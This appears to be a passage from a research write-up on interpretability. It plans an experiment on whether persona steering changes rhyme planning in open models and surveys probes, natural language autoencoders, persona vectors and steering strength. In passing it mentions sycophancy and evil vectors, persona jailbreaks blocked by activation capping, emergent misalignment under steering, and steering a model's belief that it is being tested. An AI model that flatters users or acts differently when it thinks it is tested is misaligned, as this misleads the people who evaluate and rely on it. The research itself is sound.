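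Most of the planning features' influence passes through other features, including some that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the accountant feature raises the probability of "an" directly because the two happen to point in similar directions inside the network. When they repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker, and amplifying the planning features did harm as often as good.

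Rhyme features are harder to find because Qwen3 represents a sound such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Hanna and Ameisen's rule checks the ten tokens that activate a feature most strongly. All of them must be shorter than five characters, no word may appear more than five times, and at least seven must start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. Most features that pass are relevant, but the rule misses a fair number of other relevant ones. If no rhyme feature shows up in a pirate couplet, the rule may have missed it.

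To test whether these features control the rhyme, they changed them at the end of the first line, multiplying the couplet's own rhyme features by −3 and setting those of a randomly chosen couplet to seven times their original values. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Qwen3 14B gets only about 60% of its rhymes right without intervention, so this is a substantial effect and good evidence of forward planning.

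To test for backward planning, the steered model was given the original second line and the steered one, each without its last word, and asked to complete them. If the earlier words in the steered line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have completed that line with the rhyme more often. It used the rhyme about equally often for both lines, so although steering had changed the earlier words, those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

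This seems to conflict with *What's the plan?*, which found backward planning in every model, including the Qwen3 family. The different tests may explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place while the model completed the lines. Together these push strongly toward the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. *What's the plan?* deletes the first line, so the remaining words are the only source of the rhyme. Its test is probably more sensitive, so Qwen3 models probably do prepare their rhymes, but only weakly.

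Sparse autoencoders provide features similar to those of transcoders, but they split up an activation instead of a layer's computation. *What's the plan?* found one such feature, number 5862 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 "-ight" couplets, it was also active at the line break after the first line, when the rhyme was still to come, but not at the line break after the second, when the rhyme was complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not respond at line breaks, which fits with the failure of steering there. The Gemma feature also affects the rhyme. Steering at the line break with the difference between its direction and that of a feature for "-eep" switched 832 of 1,000 completions to "-ight".

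This feature is close to ideal for a persona experiment because the second line break serves as a control. If the pirate vector raises the feature's activity at both line breaks, the vector is probably just adding an offset. A change at the first line break alone would be better evidence that the plan has changed. However, the feature responds to the whole "-ight" family, so it can't distinguish "night" from "fight".

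Steering affects features somewhat differently than it affects probes, because a feature stays at zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A small offset may have no effect on a silent feature, while a slightly larger one switches it on. A steered activation may also be unlike anything in the transcoder's training data, in which case the features capture less of the layer's computation. The researcher can check for this by comparing the transcoder's reconstruction error with and without the pirate vector. Hanna and Ameisen's maps of connections between features hold attention patterns fixed, so they would not show a persona that works by changing which tokens the heads attend to.

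The computing requirements are manageable if somebody else has trained the transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen report that their experiments need at least 40 gigabytes of GPU memory and about a day on a single H200, a high-end chip, with 3 terabytes of disk space recommended. Tracing one prompt in the 14-billion-parameter model takes a minute or two. The guide *Gemma Scope 2* on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, points to ready-made transcoders for Gemma 3 27B.

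### Turning the activation into text

Probes and features can only detect what a researcher has trained or labeled them to detect. If the pirate's line is heading for an ending that nobody thought of, a probe for "night" and "fight" will miss it. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method without a fixed list of answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only this description and has to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

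$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The versions for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 with the carrot couplet. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and contained the word "habit". To test whether this reflected a plan, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the resulting activations, and added it at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most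 common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have promoted that word. They also tried a more direct test, replacing the activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction, but it had no effect in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they used an autoencoder trained on the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

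The choice of layer could matter for open models too. kitft's *NLA Models*, the collection of released versions, covers four of them, each at one layer:

| Model | Layer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 |

Of these models, only Gemma-3-27B has a known planning site at the line break, and patching there worked best at layer 33. The plan may still be readable at layer 41, but the researcher should first check that the descriptions change when "fear" replaces "fright". ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* is an independent version for a newer model, but no published test shows that this model plans its rhymes at the line break.

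The descriptions contain many errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives an example from the carrot couplet, where the description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" although the prompt contains nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighboring tokens. That check is harder to apply to a couplet, because the plan is concentrated around the line break. The researcher can generate several descriptions of the same activation and count how many mention "night", but the verbalizer may repeat a mistake.

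A deeper problem for finding plans is that the verbalizer is itself a language model that can rhyme. If the activation encodes only that the text is a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the verbalizer could come up with "rabbit" on its own. Its initial training encourages this, because it learns to imitate summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 lists what a model would use to predict the next words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some supporting evidence, citing a finding by Anurin that the released open versions mostly summarize their input and rely heavily on invented quotations.

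A good reconstruction score doesn't show that the planned word was read correctly. The version for Gemma-3-27B explains 71% of the variance, and the difference between "night" and "fight" could easily lie in the other 29%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time, which is the right approach here because the only claim that matters is which word the model planned.

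Steering adds to these difficulties because the verbalizer also describes the added vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 toward and away from the idea that it was being tested, and the descriptions mentioned testing more often in the first case and less often in the second. They see this as evidence that the method tracks what the model believes, though a verbalizer that merely described the added vector would produce the same result. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this sensitivity directly by adding vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their autoencoder named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

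With the pirate vector on, the descriptions will probably mention pirates. Because their length is limited, this leaves less room for the plan, and a verbalizer that has just written "pirate" may then suggest a pirate-themed rhyme. The method also rescales every activation to the same length. If the added vector is as long as the original activation and perpendicular to it, rescaling shrinks the original activation's contribution to 71% of its former size. That alone could make the word "night" drop out of the description.

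Subtracting $\alpha v$ from the activation before it reaches the verbalizer may help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested such arithmetic on the four released versions by combining activations in the pattern of "king − man + woman" and checking whether the description named the fourth word of the analogy. It did in 80% to 87% of cases when the activations came from the words themselves, and it almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The paper did not test persona vectors or plans, and at layer 41 the subtraction has the same limits as it does for a probe. The researcher can also give the verbalizer the pirate vector by itself. If the description mentions fighting, there is reason to distrust "fight" as a reading of the plan. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) tried this informally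 with individual features of Gemma-3-27B and got passable descriptions for some of them.

Bazzani and Mossing fed the verbalizer with activations from many layers, which made it as good as or better than the original on most of their tests. They also found that as training continued, reconstruction improved but the verbalizer got worse at describing a model's unwritten steps in math problems. Those steps are arguably the closest thing in their tests to a planned rhyme.

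Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each reading then requires the verbalizer to generate about 500 tokens, which is impractical for every token of a long conversation but practical for one line break per couplet. Because the descriptions contain errors, they are best used to suggest endings that the researcher hadn't considered and can then test with a probe and an intervention.

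### Plans longer than a word

An agent's plan may be a series of actions, which a score for one word cannot capture. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, trained a decoder to read such plans from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the model moved through a grid toward a goal. The decoder takes the activations of three tokens at one layer and outputs the next ten moves, each up, down, left or right.

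The decoder predicts all ten moves at once. If it predicted one move at a time, it could base each move on its earlier predictions, so it might produce a coherent route that the model had never represented. Arghal and colleagues also compared decoders of different sizes. If the decoder were solving the maze itself, larger decoders should do consistently better, but they did not.

The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations taken after the model's written reasoning, and 42% of the time from those taken before it. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning worked better, giving the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes through a grid often repeat the same move several times. The 7.3% is also only about 22 of the 300 test routes.

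A researcher could use this method to ask whether a cautious persona and a reckless one plan different routes through the same grid. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the persona vector would not shift its output by a constant that the researcher could subtract, so it would be safer to retrain the decoder on steered runs. But there is not yet good evidence that the model uses the information the decoder reads. When Arghal and colleagues patched these kinds of tokens one layer at a time, the model's actions did not change. The actions changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action.

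## Building the persona vector and setting its strength

Besides a planning site and a way to read it, the experiment needs a vector that gives the Assistant a pirate persona. Researchers build such a vector from the model's own answers.

### The recipe

For the pirate, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write several system prompts (instructions that precede the user's message) that ask for the persona, such as "You are a pirate with thirty years at sea", and several that ask for the contrast, such as "Respond as yourself".
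2. Put the same questions to the model under both sets of prompts, and sample answers.
3. Have another model judge the answers. Discard pirate answers that do not sound like a pirate, contrast answers that do, and any that make no sense.
4. At one layer, average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then over the answers in each set.
5. Subtract the contrast average from the pirate average.

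The result is called a difference in means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \bar{h}_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \bar{h}_\ell(x)$$

Here $T$ is the set of pirate answers, $N$ the set of contrast answers, and $\bar{h}_\ell(x)$ the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of answer $x$. Steering then sets $h' = h + \alpha v$ at the chosen tokens.

Both sets answer the same questions, so shared features such as grammar and topic largely cancel. All the differences remain, so the questions for the couplet experiment should ask for prose. If the pirate answered in verse, the vector could include favorite line endings such as "sea" and would then push the model toward those rhymes directly.

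Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this recipe in Anthropic's work on persona vectors. Their pipeline needs only a trait's name and description, which a language model uses to write the prompts and questions. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used the same pipeline in *Steer Like the LLM*, with five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions. They generated ten answers for each pairing of instruction and question, which gave 1,000 answers per set of instructions before filtering.

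Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and making up facts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, so the vectors influence character. They also found that a persona vector is active before the response starts and predicts which persona the model will adopt. So when a couplet prompt ends at the line break, information about the speaker may be present at the same point as the plan.

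Their contrast prompts ask for the opposite of the trait. For humor, one tells the model to be serious and avoid jokes. A vector built from these prompts runs from one extreme to the other, with the ordinary Assistant somewhere in between. The couplet experiment compares a pirate with the unsteered Assistant, so the ordinary Assistant is the better contrast for its vector.

### From traits to whole characters

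A persona such as a pirate involves more than one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they used five system prompts and asked the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 answers. They collected another 1,200 answers for the default Assistant, using four prompts that told the model to behave normally and one run with no system prompt.

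A judge model separated answers that fully played the role from those in which the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. Lu and colleagues averaged each group into its own role vector, provided it had at least ten answers. To test whose plan it is, the couplet experiment needs the vector from answers that fully played the pirate, because an AI that uses a few nautical phrases is still the Assistant.

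These role vectors are averages with nothing subtracted yet. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all fully played roles. This axis lines up closely with the main direction along which the roles differ. Roles like consultant and analyst are at one end, and ghosts, hermits and bards are at the other. In Qwen 3 32B, the pirate is among the five roles least similar to the Assistant.

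The axis is also part of any pirate vector that uses the Assistant as its contrast. If $r_P$ is the pirate's average, $r_A$ the Assistant's and $\bar{r}$ the average over all roles, then

$$r_P - r_A = (r_P - \bar{r}) - (r_A - \bar{r})$$

The first bracket distinguishes a pirate from other characters, and the second is the Assistant Axis. Steering with the full vector therefore makes the speaker both more of a pirate and less of an Assistant. To separate the two effects, a researcher can steer with each bracket alone.

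Lu and colleagues' steering experiments show what the second part does. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which unsteered models usually play while still calling themselves an AI. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" and steered away from the Assistant at every token. All three models became more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen invented human lives, such as that of an economist born in São Paulo, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters. Because the prompt still named the role, the results show that the axis controls how fully a model adopts a role, but not that a role vector can create a pirate without a prompt.

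Stronger steering pushed Llama and Gemma into mystical, poetic prose. This could confound an experiment on couplets, because making the model more poetic might change how it rhymes, regardless of its persona.

The axis seems to exist before chat training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took it from chat-trained models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had only learned to predict text. When steered toward the Assistant, the base models completed openings such as "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. So chat training appears to build on characters the base models could already produce. This fits the view that the Assistant is one character among many, but it does not show whether those characters share a planner.

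Gemma-3-27B, the best candidate for the planning measurement, is not one of these three models, so a researcher would have to collect the answers and compute the vector again for it.

### Choosing the layer and the form of the intervention

Trait vectors are easier to validate than role vectors because a judge can score a single quality from 0 to 100. However, they can be poor tests of whether a persona affects planning. An "aggressive" vector could favor the word "fight" simply because the two words are related in meaning. A role such as a librarian or a pirate changes the speaker more broadly, but it also brings a dialect, a setting and favorite subjects.

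Choosing which layers to steer means balancing a convincing persona against a clean measurement. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the strength where a judge rated coherence at 80 out of 100. A difference-in-means vector added at one layer produced an average trait score of 46 in Llama-3.2-3B, 50 in Llama-3.1-8B and 75 in Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors they trained to imitate the effect of a prompt and added at every layer scored between 96 and 99. But steering every layer also alters the layers where the plan forms and where the researcher reads it, while steering a single early layer leaves the rest of the computation to the model.

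It also helps to leave several layers between the vector and the planning site. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how close steered activations come to those produced by a persona prompt. At the layer where they added a vector, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. A few layers later, they were closer. The later layers apparently convert the added vector into something more like the model's usual representation of a persona, so a reading taken at the steering layer may reflect an artificial state.

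Prompts also affect some tokens strongly and others almost not at all, while a constant vector pushes equally at every token. If a pirate prompt barely affects the line break, a constant vector could change the plan there in a way that a pirate prompt would not. To check this, the researcher can compare how far the prompt and the steering each move the line-break activation along $v$.

Another option is activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed to keep models in the Assistant persona. With $v$ scaled to length 1, they replace

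$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activation points along $v$. If the product is below the threshold $\tau$, the rule raises it to $\tau$; otherwise, the rule leaves the activation alone. With a threshold of 10, for example, a product of 4 goes up by 6. Capping along the Assistant Axis, at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on the capability tests. These jailbreaks are prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training.

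The same rule could hold a model at a typical pirate level without pushing it further than necessary, but it has two drawbacks for reading plans. The shift is different for every activation, so the researcher can no longer correct a probe with one constant. Capping also makes all activations below the threshold equal along $v$, which removes any part of the difference between "night" and "fight" that lies along that direction. Plain addition keeps such differences, so it is the better default here.

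### How much to add

The number $\alpha$ means little by itself. If activations at a layer have an average length of 200 and the vector has a length of 20, then $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by a tenth of its length and $\alpha = 5$ by half. At another layer or in another model, the same $\alpha$ could be negligible or overwhelming. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength relative to the activation:

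$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the vector scaled to length 1. Lu and colleagues instead scaled their vectors to the average length of the activations at that layer. Their version suits the couplet experiment better, because every token receives the same shift and a probe's offset stays constant.

Only a limited range of strengths is usable. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers literary prose between calm and storm, tried eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 in each of 28 layers. Steering middle layers at moderate to high strength had the most effect, but coherence fell as strength rose. Steering from calm to storm was also easier than the reverse, so a strength that works for one persona may not work for its opposite. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used vectors in the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B.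 All 313 responses were coherent enough at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why a useful range of strengths exists. As strength increases, words related to the target concept become more likely, and at some point unrelated words start to become less likely. A moderate strength therefore focuses the text on the concept, which in a pirate couplet may favor "fight" over "night".

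In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied in detail how coherence collapses. They built vectors for six personas, including a humorous one and a defeatist one they called "loser", and steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at all response tokens. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for the trait and for coherence. The scores below are for sample answers from Qwen2.5-7B, with a system prompt that already asked for the persona.

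| Strength α | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Defeatist: trait | Defeatist: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

In the last row, the humorous answer about recycling is mostly the word "like". The judge still gives it 55.9 for humor, so a trait score alone cannot show that a vector is usable.

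Standard tests of ability miss this collapse, so a good score doesn't show that a model steered toward a pirate persona can still finish a couplet. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many school and university subjects, scores stayed within 0.5% for every persona except the one that makes up facts, even at strengths where the text had broken down. This is likely because the exam needs only very short answers, while the breakdown develops over longer text. Tests of fluency and instruction-following also failed to predict the collapse reliably. Anthropic reported lower MMLU scores from steering, but in models first trained on flawed data and then steered away from the resulting bad traits.

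### Three heads that carry the persona

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from steering the residual stream. A vector computed from this running sum also picks up differences unrelated to the persona, and steering amplifies them. They looked for where the persona first enters the stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of the persona vector changes sharply at the attention block of layer 20 and stays stable afterward. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happens at layer 14.

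Within that layer, they computed a separate difference in means for each attention head and scored the head by

$$s_i = \langle f(o_i)\,W_i,\ f(\mathrm{attention})\rangle$$

where $f(o_i)$ is the difference in the head's output, $W_i$ the weights that write this output into the residual stream, and $f(\mathrm{attention})$ the difference in the output of the whole attention block. A high score means that the head contributes a lot to the persona direction. The same three heads came out on top for nearly every persona: 3, 5 and 28 in the Qwen model, and 24, 30 and 32 in the Llama model. The exception was making up facts in Qwen, for which the best heads were in layer 19.

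The researchers prompted Qwen to adopt the persona and switched off the high-scoring heads, starting with those in layer 20. The trait score dropped sharply, but coherence and MMLU scores did not. Switching off random heads had no such effect. So the model itself uses these heads to express a persona when prompted.

Steering only the three heads also did less damage to coherence. Izawa and colleagues compared the average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humor in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 17.8 with ordinary residual-stream steering and 60.7 with the three heads. Across six personas, each amplified and suppressed, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

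This is less certain to work in Gemma-3-27B. The smaller Gemma-3-12B has no single persona layer. Steering its attention output raised the trait score at several layers between layers 18 and 28, out of 48. If the same proportions hold in the larger model, which has 62 layers, the persona would form at roughly layers 23 to 36, overlapping with the layers where the rhyme reaches the line break. A vector at one head or layer might then introduce only part of the persona before the plan forms. Encouragingly, coherence in Gemma-3-12B did not fall even at the highest trait score.

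### Before or after the plan forms

The pirate vector can change the model's plan if it is on during the first line and at the line break. If it comes on only at the first token of the second line, the plan at the line break is exactly the Assistant's, because later tokens cannot change the activations there, and the vector can affect only how the model carries out that plan.

The layer where the vector is added also matters. In Gemma-3-27B, heads in layers 28 and 30 deliver the rhyme information to the line break, so a vector added there at layer 40 comes too late to affect the plan as it forms. If the vector is added only at the line break and not at "fright", the heads may attend differently, but the information they can read from "fright" is unchanged.

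| Tokens with the vector on | Can change the plan at the line break | Can act directly on the last word |
|---|---|---|
| First line and line break | Yes | No |
| Second line only | No | Yes |
| Both lines | Yes | Yes |

These entries follow from the order of the computation. No published experiment appears to have compared persona steering before and after a plan forms. The comparison matters because many studies, including that of Izawa and colleagues, steer only the response. If the prompt ends at the line break, steering only the response would leave the plan there unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that plans don't depend on the speaker. Steering only the second line is still a useful control because it shows how often the vector changes the last word without changing the plan at the line break.

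The schedule that stops at the line break is the cleanest test, provided the pirate's voice survives once the vector is off. Results from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, suggest that it may. They steered models for only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, on tasks such as refusing harmful requests, being polite and formatting a final answer. This often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less loss of ability. The effect on formatting lasted through a stretch of reasoning. They leave open whether the effect persists through a changed internal state or through the words already written. In a couplet, an opening "Arr" could be enough to sustain the pirate's voice, so the researcher might give both speakers the same first words.

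Their tasks did not include personas, and a study of personality steering is less encouraging. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, derived vectors for five standard personality traits from 406 fictional characters and added them at the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.3 70B. The vectors reliably changed which statements the model picked from a list to describe itself, but they had little influence on free text, and a character description in the prompt easily overrode them. Output turned to gibberish beyond a strength of 0.4. Steering the whole first line is therefore safer than steering only at the line break.

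The right strength also depends on the schedule. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 in a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token, but at most 5 when steering all prompt tokens and 3 when steering every token. A comparison of schedules can therefore confuse the effect of timing with the effect of the total amount of steering. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) is designed to avoid this by fixing the direction, layer, strength per token and total amount, and varying only which tokens are steered. The couplet experiment can do the same by steering equal numbers of tokens before and after the line break.

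### When a vector is good enough

Before reading any plans, the researcher should test the vector at each strength on couplets set aside for this purpose.

The persona has to be present in the second lines, and a vector that works on long answers may have no visible effect in eight words. A judge model that does not know which lines are steered can rate how clearly a pirate is speaking. Izawa and colleagues found that people agreed with their judge model in 92.8% of comparisons for traits and 91.7% for coherence. But each comparison paired a high-scoring text with a very low-scoring one, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the judge rates borderline cases. A person should therefore read a sample of lines near the cutoff.

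The text also has to be coherent, and a coherence score of 80 is a reasonable minimum. Heyman and Vandeputte used 80 as a reference point, as did Izawa and colleagues. Comparing personas at the same coherence is fairer than comparing them at the same $\alpha$, because one vector may reduce coherence far more than another.

Rhyme should be measured separately, because a sensible pirate line can still fail to rhyme. At every strength, the researcher should count how many second lines rhyme with the first and compare the rate with the unsteered model's. With 200 couplets and a true rate of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 88% could be chance, but a fall to 75% could not. If the rate drops that far, keeping only the couplets that still rhyme could bias the experiment toward finding that the plan stays the same, because those may be the couplets in which the vector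 disturbed the plan least.

The researcher then chooses the lowest strength at which the model clearly sounds like a pirate, writes coherent lines, and rhymes at a nearly normal rate, and uses it for the rest of the experiment. If no strength meets all three criteria, it may help to steer fewer tokens, steer only selected heads, or choose a milder character than a pirate.

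## Checking that the vector changes the speaker and not the content

The experiment requires steering to change only the speaker. Keeping the prompt's tokens identical removes one source of error, but the vector can add another. The pirate answers used to compute it differ from the Assistant's in topic, vocabulary and style as well as in speaker. If the pirate answers are mostly about ships, steering adds ships to a couplet about something else.

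Suppose the first line ends in "free", and the unsteered model ends the second line with "sea" 10% of the time. If the pirate vector multiplies the odds of "sea" by five, that share rises to 36%. A probe at the line break would detect more plans for "sea", and the researcher might conclude that the pirate plans differently from the Assistant. But the Assistant might have chosen "sea" just as often if the topic had been ships.

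This kind of leakage threatens only one of the three possible results, a changed plan with shared machinery, because a change of subject would look the same as a change of speaker. If the plan stays the same under a strong vector that carries both the pirate persona and the topic of the sea, then neither affects it. If the pirate's plan forms at a different token, or has no effect in the Assistant's run, some extra content about the sea would not explain the difference.

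### How a topic gets into a vector

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes an experiment that deliberately skews the data toward one topic. The researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five groups by topic. They built one set of vectors from the natural mix of topics and another from samples of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group. Each vector was the average for one concept minus the average over all concepts, much like a pirate's average minus the average over all roles.

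The skewed vectors pointed mostly toward the topic: their cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The steering score, which combines the concept's presence with fluency and relevance on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic direction from the skewed vectors brought the score back to 0.583. So removing the topic does no harm when the experimenter knows what it is and the topic is unrelated to the concept.

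The sea has a lot to do with pirates, though. The paper's own method, which needs no topic labels and scored 0.543 on the skewed data, would probably not help either. It keeps the directions along which the target concept varies more than the others. If the other roles are librarians and lawyers, the sea is one of those directions, because only the pirate's answers vary much in how nautical they are. The comparison set would need a fisherman and a naval historian, who also talk about the sea but don't have the pirate's character.

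A researcher can see roughly what a vector contains by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The "sad" vector raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector raised those of "urgent" and "bankrupt". They had built each vector from stories on 100 topics, so no single topic should dominate, yet "bankrupt" describes a situation more than a feeling. If a pirate vector raises the scores of "sea" and "rum" as well as "ye", any nautical rhyme it produces may come from content the vector added rather than from the change of speaker.

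### Whether a vector is a hidden word

If adding a vector had the same effect as inserting a word, steering would have no advantage over a persona prompt. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two were equivalent in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They computed each vector from a single pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings".

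One test compared the wedding vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of each sentence. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On sentences about weddings, the vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value and the word reduced it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector barely changed perplexity (0.994), while the word raised it to 1.132.

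Turner and colleagues also tested an anger vector, "Anger" minus "Calm", which they normally took from layer 20. If this vector were a hidden word, it should also work when built from the words' embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them. Adding the embeddings at layer 20 made the text barely angrier, if at all. Activations from just before layer 2 had a larger but inconsistent effect. Turner and colleagues conclude that the layers in between produce most of the steering effect. However, part of the gap may come from a difference in strength, since early activations are much smaller in magnitude and the embedding test used the same multiplier.

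The perplexity result is the better evidence that a vector is not a hidden word, but a vector can still favor particular words. The wedding vector made "bride" about five times as likely on average, so the factor of five in the "sea" example is realistic. At the best layer, wedding words appeared in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without steering. Turner and colleagues wanted to change the topic, but a persona vector could do so by accident.

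### How much of a role a vector restores

The project *Cool as a Cucumber* compared vectors directly with persona prompts, using models that include the chat-trained Gemma-3-27B. It studied how models play objects, animals, groups, mythical beings and people, from socks and elm trees to dragons and lawyers. It measured the probability that a model gives to replies written in the role. Without the system prompt that assigns the role, the model at first gives these replies very low probability, but its predictions improve as it infers the role from the reply itself. Gemma's predictions improve quickly but never fully reach the probabilities it gave with the prompt.

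Adding a role vector in place of the prompt restored most of the expected behavior. For the couplet experiment, a researcher could express this as a fraction,

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{vector}} - L_{\text{none}}}{L_{\text{prompt}} - L_{\text{none}}}$$

where each $L$ is the average log-probability of the words in second lines written under a pirate prompt. $R$ is 0 if the vector does nothing and 1 if it fully replaces the prompt. It is useful to compute $R$ separately for words such as "ye" and words such as "sea". A vector that restores "sea" much better than "ye" carries the pirate's subject more than the pirate's voice.

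The vectors worked least well for roles with minds, such as lawyer, dragon and biologist, with all six ways of computing them. Having a mind mattered more than having a body that moves, and the effect was particularly strong for goal-directed behavior. It also appeared in a word-guessing task that was not used to build the vectors.

One possible reason is that there is less to restore. According to the project, models playing a lawyer or a professor answer much as they do without a role, which would not apply to a dragon. Another suggestion from the project is that training data contains many conflicting accounts of what people want and feel but few of what socks do, so a sock's vector is cleaner. A more worrying possibility is that a sock differs from the Assistant mainly in what it talks about, and that vectors capture subject matter better than they capture a mind.

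The finding is a problem for the couplet experiment, whatever the reason for it. A pirate has goals, so the vector may leave out part of the character, possibly including whatever affects planning. If the plan then stayed at "night", the researcher could not tell whether the pirate plans like the Assistant or the vector had produced too little of the pirate. A high $R$ for the whole line would make the second explanation less likely.

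### How the model represents different speakers

Whether a vector can isolate the speaker also depends on how the model distinguishes between speakers. To study this for emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, gave each party a random emotion, and computed vectors for each party's emotion during both parties' turns.

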